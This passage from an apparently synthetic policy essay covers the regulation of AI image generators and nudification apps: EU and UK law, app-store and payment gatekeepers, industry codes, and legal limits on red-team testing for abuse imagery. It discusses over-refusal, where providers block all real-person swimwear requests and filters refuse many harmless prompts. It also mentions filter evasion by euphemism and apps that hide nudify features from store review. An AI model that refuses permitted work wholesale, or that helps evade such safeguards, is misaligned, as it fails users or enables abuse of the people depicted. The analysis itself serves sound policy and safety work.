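Britain has gone further than the EU in punishing people who make the images. England and Wales already banned sharing an intimate image of someone without consent, whether real or fake. In 2025 Parliament also made it a crime to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, and the government brought these offences into force in early 2026. Someone who makes a fake nude from a neighbour's photograph and shows it to nobody can therefore commit a crime in England, while the EU's ban may not cover them. For the sharing offence, English law also treats breasts, buttocks and genitals as exposed if only underwear covers them. This is stricter than the EU's definition, but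 whether it applies to a bikini is open to argument.

Shultz and colleagues report that British rules now also require the removal of AI-made intimate images within 48 hours. The EU has no fixed deadline, so a woman in Paris who finds a fake nude of herself online may wait longer for its removal than a woman in London or Chicago, even though the EU has done more to stop companies from offering tools that make such images.

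### What providers still decide

In the EU, the new ban takes away providers' discretion over only some sexual images of identifiable adults and of children. Providers can still decide whether to allow nude pictures of invented adults, so Midjourney can keep forbidding all nudity and SpaceXSI can keep permitting some. The ban doesn't cover gore, hateful images or political campaign pictures, though other laws may apply to people who publish them.

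X's rule against putting real people in bikinis is now a voluntary restriction that goes beyond the ban. X adopted it under pressure from several governments at once. It could drop the rule without breaking Article 5, so long as no intimate parts were visible, but it would still face the Commission's investigation and national privacy laws. Sexual poses in ordinary clothes are also outside Article 5 unless they amount to sexually explicit activity.

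Under the ban, a provider that can't reliably tell whether a bikini is transparent may find it safer to refuse all requests to put real people in swimwear. If many providers do this, the practical limit will be stricter than the legal one, and users will see only an unexplained refusal.

### The first days of the EU ban

Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, checked the ten most-visited nudification websites on the morning of 2 December. Nine were still accessible from Germany and Italy. The ten sites received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide. Many offered to turn a photograph into an explicit video, with a menu of sex acts and poses.

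No regulator could have closed these sites within hours, so the fact that they were still online on the first morning is weak evidence about enforcement. It does show that the threat of a fine had not persuaded their owners to leave the European market in the four months since the regulation entered into force. The sites' main precaution was to ask users to tick a box or click through a warning to confirm that they had consent. Recital 12 requires systems intended for intimate images to have appropriate means of collecting and demonstrating consent reliably. The sites' defence looks poor, because anyone can tick a box whether or not they have consent.

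Mantzarlis also tested ten sites by uploading a photorealistic picture of a person who did not exist. None rejected it because of its content, eight began to undress the person without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. Using an invented person avoided making a nude picture of anybody real, but it also means that none of the results was a forbidden image, since the ban covers only identifiable people. A site might have software that recognises invented faces and relaxes its checks for them. This is unlikely, but a regulator who wants to fine the site may have to rule it out.

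The proposed solution is to give regulators full access to how the sites process photographs, or to let testers use real photographs that people have donated. The second idea seems workable under the current text. A volunteer could give the tester full consent, and the tester could then upload the photograph without offering the site any proof of consent. The tester would break no rule, and if the site produced a nude picture, that would show that it doesn't check consent.

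The investigation found several companies that regulators could approach more easily than the sites' owners. The sites relied on mainstream firms such as Cloudflare and Google, and Meta was running advertisements for the platform behind one of them. At least two sites sent photographs to a model they labelled Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. On the first day of the ban, the Commission used a different law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Meta, Google Search and the two big app stores what they were doing about nudification apps.

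The audit of the European Parliament by Shultz and colleagues, published in October, found that for 26 members, the search engine still listed pages from websites that had already gone offline, for example because the authorities had seized them. The new ban doesn't require search engines to delete such entries, and it doesn't clearly cover pages that put a politician's portrait next to a link to a nudification tool. Shultz and colleagues want regulators to apply the ban to these "gateway" pages, and search engines to remove every result for a website once the authorities have seized it. They also want regulators to act on their own initiative, because the women in the pictures usually have to find and report them themselves.

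## Which lessons carry over to AI providers, and which do not?

According to the argument from precedent, the remedies that worked for studios, broadcasters and advertisers should also work for AI providers, because they share the same drafting problem and the same incentives. All of them must describe forbidden pictures before anyone has made them. Each company also benefits when its industry looks responsible, and benefits more if it alone cheats.

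The conclusion follows only if somebody can keep an offender from reaching an audience, a third premise that people who cite the old codes tend to leave out. The remedies worked where somebody could, as with Hollywood's seal while the studios owned the cinemas, and mostly failed where nobody could.

### Is it the same drafting problem?

AI providers face almost the same difficulty in wording rules as Hollywood did. *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here* (Gahntz, 2023) describes how Midjourney once blocked words about the human reproductive system, so a prompt containing "cervix" produced no picture. Like Hollywood's list of forbidden words, this kind of filter blocks a biology teacher but does little to stop a user who knows a euphemism.

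The purpose of the rules carries over less well. The older codes mostly protected audiences, but an adult who privately asks a model for a picture is its only viewer. A rule meant to spare families embarrassment in front of the television gives a provider little reason to refuse a private request for a nude image of a fictional adult. The provider may have other reasons to refuse, such as having children among its users, but it has to argue for them separately.

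The old industry codes tolerated content that was implied rather than shown, but this is too lenient for altered photographs of real people, because a suggestive picture can harm the woman in it even if she is fully dressed.

Mistakes also matter more at scale. Suppose one request in 10,000 is for a forbidden picture, and a filter catches 99% of those requests but wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. In a million requests, it would block 99 forbidden ones and 9,999 harmless ones, or about a hundred harmless requests for each forbidden one. A script reviewer with the same error rates would wrongly object to one harmless script in a hundred, and the producer would write back to dispute the objection.

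Producers and advertising agencies also needed the reviewer's goodwill because they would submit more scripts. An AI user can try thirty wordings in ten minutes from a throwaway account. But the provider can log all thirty attempts, whereas the broadcasters' Code Authority saw only what went on the air. A provider can use these logs to find persistent offenders and can check samples to estimate how many harmless requests it refuses. Gahntz suggested that companies consider publishing how often they reject prompts and why. The logs also record in detail what people privately wanted to see, so an outside reviewer should probably get samples without names.

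*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026), a study of German law, notes that a company that only releases a model has no such logs.

Gahntz draws lessons from social media moderation instead of the older codes. Moderation is the better precedent for handling millions of items from strangers. But an AI provider makes the picture, as a studio does, while a platform decides what to do with other people's posts, so the older codes are the closer precedent in that respect.

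### Are the incentives the same?

They are similar for the large providers. In the ten-firm example, one defector can bring back the whole risk of a law if lawmakers react to the worst case. Grok was such a case, and the EU's ban also applies to providers with stricter policies. Those providers would have benefited from a joint code that could restrain xAI, if xAI had been willing to sign one.

Support for a voluntary scheme does not guarantee that its members will follow it. *Collaborative Approaches to AI Governance* (Cheong, 2024), a dissertation by a former South Korean media regulator, recounts the failure of the Internet Content Rating Association, which asked website owners to label their pages so that parents could filter them. Microsoft publicly backed the association in 1999, and the EU and Germany helped pay for labelling tools. But even the association's own members declined to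 label their sites, and it closed in 2010. Its former chief executive concluded that it had never given website owners a convincing reason to take part.

Complying with an industry code would end a nudification site's business, whereas the ten-firm example assumes that complying costs each firm only a little. No seal or fine from a trade body will persuade such a site to join, so any remedy depends on the companies that the site needs to operate.

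### Who could turn an offender away?

| Gatekeeper | What it can withhold | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|
| App store | Installation on phones | Websites, and apps that hide a feature |
| Search engine | Easy discovery | Anyone who already has the address |
| Model-hosting site | Downloads of models and add-ons | Anyone with an earlier copy |
| Payment company | Income from cards | Free tools and other ways to pay |

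App stores are the closest equivalent to the studios' cinemas, because Apple and Google review apps before offering them. After users began using Grok to undress people in images, Apple found both the X and Grok apps in breach of its guidelines, demanded a moderation plan and rejected an update, according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*. In a letter to senators quoted in MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026), Apple said it then decided that the X app was largely fixed but the Grok app was not, and warned that it might remove Grok. xAI made further changes, and Grok stayed in the store.

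Apple's threat seems to have had more effect than most regulators did that month. But Apple made it privately, so other developers couldn't use it to learn what standard they had to meet.

The stores have done worse with less famous apps. In January 2026 a campaign group's researchers found 55 nudification apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store (Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026)). For the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026), the same researchers set up four accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy, two of them with parental controls. They searched for fourteen terms, downloaded the first fifteen results for each, and tested the apps on AI-generated pictures of fictitious women. Both stores blocked searches for "nudify" and "undress", but other searches led to such apps, and the researchers counted 135 that the boy could reach.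 Many were rated suitable for his age, because both stores rely on developers' descriptions of their own apps.

Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, writes that the two companies made $3.9 billion from these apps. According to the Tech Transparency Project, that figure is the apps' own worldwide revenue. The stores take only a share of it, and some of it must come from ordinary face-swapping and video-making. But even a small share gives the stores a reason not to examine the apps too closely.

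Apple tightened its rules three days after the researchers asked it for comment. *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes* (Rechsteiner, 2026) reports that apps must now actively prevent and remove non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones. Under another new rule, developers who disguise an app's purpose during review and add a nudification feature after approval can lose their accounts as well as the app.

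Such deception was common. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) reports on a network of more than 400 apps and websites that looked like innocent tools until the user had installed them. Apple removed 19 apps, according to *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (AppleInsider, 2026). The Tech Transparency Project found that removed apps still worked on its test phones. A developer can switch on a new feature in an app that people have already installed, whereas nobody could remotely add a scene to a film after Breen's staff had passed it. Pre-clearance is therefore weaker for software than for films, and a store has to keep checking apps after approving them.

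Hosting sites can withhold the models themselves. In 2022 Hugging Face, a large library of AI models, blocked downloads of a text model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from the forum 4chan. It had found no way to ensure that people would use the model only for research. According to Gahntz, some users called this censorship, and Hugging Face then published rules for similar cases. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated child abuse material, reports that enforcement of such rules varies.

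Payment companies have forced the clearest change. Civitai is a site where people share image models and add-ons, many of which reproduce a particular person's likeness. In 2025, under pressure from payment companies, it banned depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes, and made material showing real people harder to find (404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*). Its card processor still cut it off that May. Civitai then banned models of real people, telling users this was "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that the ban would significantly hamper makers of non-consensual pornography, at least for a while. Civitai also cited new laws, so the payment companies were not solely responsible for the change.

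Someone who runs a model on their own computer doesn't need an app store or a card processor. But running one takes some skill and patience, and a boy who wants to humiliate a classmate may have neither. Gatekeepers like these can probably prevent a good deal of casual abuse without having much effect on determined offenders.

### Who checks the gatekeepers?

Payment companies can also suppress lawful material, and nobody elected them to decide what people may look at. In a complaint about Mastercard's rules for adult websites, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2023) objected that sites had to give Mastercard log-in access to all their content and send it a monthly report of flagged content. The rules also prohibited the appearance of illegal conduct without specifying what was allowed. As a result, the ACLU argued, websites banned many kinds of material that the First Amendment protects.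 Mastercard's general rules go further and restrict transactions that it judges may reflect badly on its brand. This is an effect rule, like the broadcasters' rule on embarrassing viewers, but it protects Mastercard's brand instead of viewers.

It can be hard even to find out who made a decision. In 2025 the video game shops Steam and Itch.io removed or hid many adult games. Steam blamed pressure from Mastercard, relayed by payment processors. *Creative Freedom vs. Corporate Gatekeeping*, a post on illixion's personal blog (2025), quotes Mastercard's reply that it allows "all lawful purchases". The processor Stripe told Itch.io that its banks had imposed the restriction. A game designer who wanted to complain could write to three companies, and each could refer the complaint to another.

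Sherman has the opposite complaint, that Apple and Google do too little. Both complaints can be right. 404 Media's *Stripe cuts off platform used by dominatrixes* reports that Stripe dropped a gift-list service popular with sex workers while still handling payments for Civitai and another site where users made millions of pornographic AI images. Gatekeepers tend to be strict when they have little to lose, as the radio stations were with Father Coughlin.

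A gatekeeper could avoid the worst of this by publishing its rule and its reasons, giving the site notice, and letting someone outside the company hear an appeal. It could also restrict only material that is illegal or that uses a real person without consent. Civitai's first round of bans went well beyond that, since it included fetish pictures of invented adults, which don't have a victim in the same sense.

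Governments complicate matters when they pressure gatekeepers. In July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney sent letters demanding that Apple remove eight named apps and Google five (TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026)). If the apps break the law, this is ordinary enforcement. An official's private hint to a card network about a lawful website would be much closer to the pressure on insurers that the Supreme Court considered in the *Vullo* case.

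### Comics and newspapers in South Korea

Cheong's main evidence on co-regulation comes from South Korea, where industry bodies oversee both web comics and online news. Cheong interviewed 15 people, including artists, reporters, platform executives and officials, and found that the comics system worked while the news system was largely symbolic.

The comics committee made an agreement with the state's content regulator in 2016, then spent three years settling its role and funding before it opened. It replaced a crude choice between "all ages" and "adults only" with four age ratings, and wrote a detailed checklist for them. On violence, for example, the checklist covers how realistic the characters are, whether the injuries are explicit and whether the violence continues. A platform executive told Cheong that ratings had become easier to predict. Two companies, Naver and Kakao, host 90% of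 web comics and pay for the committee. Platforms follow its decisions even when they disagree, and everyone knows that the regulator can step in.

The main press body can fine a newspaper up to 10 million won, about $8,000, but has not used this power. Of its 3,024 actions from 2018 to 2022, 2,989 were cautions. Editors sometimes didn't pass its letters on to the reporters concerned. Press freedom prevents the government from backing the body, and people harmed by an article can get more from a court.

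The comparison is useful but small, and most of the people who praised the comics committee took part in it. A director at the state regulator worried that the committee was too lenient. Participants may like a system partly because they have to do little to comply.

Image providers resemble both the comics industry and the press. A few large companies make most of the well-known models, and reviewers can judge a picture faster than they can check a news story. That favours the comics approach for deciding how much blood or nudity to allow in pictures of invented people. But the comics committee rates finished works for an audience, and an age rating doesn't protect a woman depicted in a fake nude. She is more like a person harmed by a news article, who will reasonably prefer a court or the police to an industry committee. Comic artists also depended on the platforms to reach readers, while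 a user refused by one image provider can try another.

### What could providers usefully share?

A shared code should probably be narrow. Providers already agree about child abuse material and broadly agree about intimate images of real people. They differ on gore, satire and nude images of invented people, and users benefit from these differences, as television producers did when each network had its own reviewers.

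Within that narrow area, providers most need common measurements. The EU requires safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" forbidden pictures, but each company reports failures in its own way. The Technology Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) warns that a rise in harmful outputs may only mean that a company tested or detected more. A code could therefore require every provider to take the same test, including harmless prompts so that none could pass by refusing everything. An outside body would have to keep changing the prompts, or companies would train their models to pass. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* makes a related request for common standards for the reports that providers send to the American clearing house for child abuse material.

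An independent reviewer could run that test and hear appeals, but could not review every image. OpenAI's users make about 430 million images a day. If they appealed decisions on one in a million, the reviewer would get 430 appeals a day, nearly thirty times the number of opinions Breen's office wrote a day. It would have to choose cases whose rulings would settle many others, such as one on whether a leotard counts as revealing clothing.

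Published rulings on such cases would help users and filter designers, as Clearcast's paired examples help advertisers. But reviewers often can't print the picture without harming the person in it again, so readers would have to rely on a description. People could also use precise rulings to learn how far they can go. This matters less than it seems, because persistent users find the limit by trial and error anyway. Without published rulings, other users never learn why the model refused their requests.

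A removable seal is the weakest of these ideas on its own, because few people would choose an image generator by its seal, just as few viewers seem to have chosen a television station by one. The seal would matter if app stores or hosting sites required it, since a provider that lost it would then lose much of its audience. For an open-weight model, the seal could cover only a particular release. Revoking it would stop new downloads from cooperating sites but would not affect existing copies.

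### Would a joint code be legal?

A seal that app stores require is also the design most likely to draw scrutiny from competition authorities. Like the broadcasters' code, an AI code would need sanctions to work, and those sanctions could be used against it in court.

The risk of an agreement between companies depends on what it covers. A promise never to produce child abuse material restricts no lawful trade. If the largest providers all promised to refuse to make nude pictures of invented adults, they would withdraw a lawful product that some customers want. A small rival removed from the app stores for selling such pictures would then have a plausible complaint. An agreement to limit how many free images each user gets would be riskier still, because it resembles the broadcasters' limits on advertising time.

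Cheong cites warnings from two legal scholars. Evelyn Douek fears "content cartels", in which platforms jointly decide what people may say without accountability. Mark Lemley argues that detailed content rules make it harder for new competitors to enter. A million-dollar test would be a minor expense for Google but might put a start-up out of business. The code's drafters could reduce these risks by opening it to every provider on the same terms, charging small companies less, using objective criteria, and leaving each company free to set its own rules on anything the code does not cover.

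Congress could also grant an antitrust exemption, as it did for television violence in 1990. The networks adopted joint standards, but Cheong, drawing on the legal scholar Angela Campbell, reports no significant collective action to reduce violence. An exemption removes an excuse for inaction but doesn't give companies a reason to act.

### Testing for pictures that nobody may make

Breen's staff could watch a forbidden scene and then ask the studio to cut it. But testing whether an AI model can produce child abuse material may itself be a crime, because the tester would have to ask the model for some, and intentionally generating such material is illegal in the United States.

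Kale and colleagues, of Carnegie Mellon University and the child-protection charity Thorn, describe who may handle or generate abuse images under American law. Developers can compare files with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, but generally can't look at the images. Reporting hotlines can hold the images but are not allowed to generate new ones. Only law enforcement is allowed to test what a model can generate, and it might lack the money and expertise to do so.

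Developers therefore avoid such testing or use harmless stand-ins. In one experiment, Kale and colleagues trained image models on separate pictures of blond people and of people in glasses. The models could then draw blond people in glasses, although the training data contained none. Another team used glasses to stand for nudity. After the team removed 94% of the pictures of children from the training data, the model could still draw children wearing glasses. These results suggest that cleaning the training data won't reliably prevent abuse images. But glasses may be easier to combine with a face than nudity is with a child's body, so tests with stand-ins can't show how often a real model would fail.

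Britain has chosen to authorise particular testers. Lord Hanson, the minister responsible, explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that companies were legally blocked from testing or faced serious legal risk, so they could not tell when their safeguards failed. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) allows the government to make regulations that give authorised people a defence when they test for child abuse material, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images. The Act also makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to possess or supply a model adapted to produce child abuse images. In August 2026 its official text still marked that offence as not yet in force.

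The United States has no equivalent federal protection for testers. Arkansas makes an exception for them, but it doesn't protect them from federal law. The legal researcher Riana Pfefferkorn argues for a tightly limited federal safe harbour that would protect companies from prosecution for testing their own models, in Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. OpenAI wants state laws to protect prevention work done in good faith. Kale and colleagues prefer secure testing by vetted institutions.

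These proposals differ in when someone checks the tester. A good-faith rule lets a company start at once, but a prosecutor who finds the images later has to decide whether the company meant well, and an offender could claim to have been testing. Authorisation in advance avoids most of that problem and lets the government set conditions on storage, deletion and the care of staff, who may suffer trauma from what they see. But it is slower and could exclude the independent researchers who are most likely to embarrass a provider. For material this harmful, authorisation seems the better choice, provided some authorised testers don't depend on the companies for income.

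Both approaches allow testing without requiring it, so a provider can choose not to find out whether its model produces abuse images. The EU puts more pressure on providers to test, because safeguards count as adequate only if they demonstrably work. But its exception for testers depends on national law, so a provider in a country without that exception may have to prove that its model won't produce abuse images even though it can't legally test for this.
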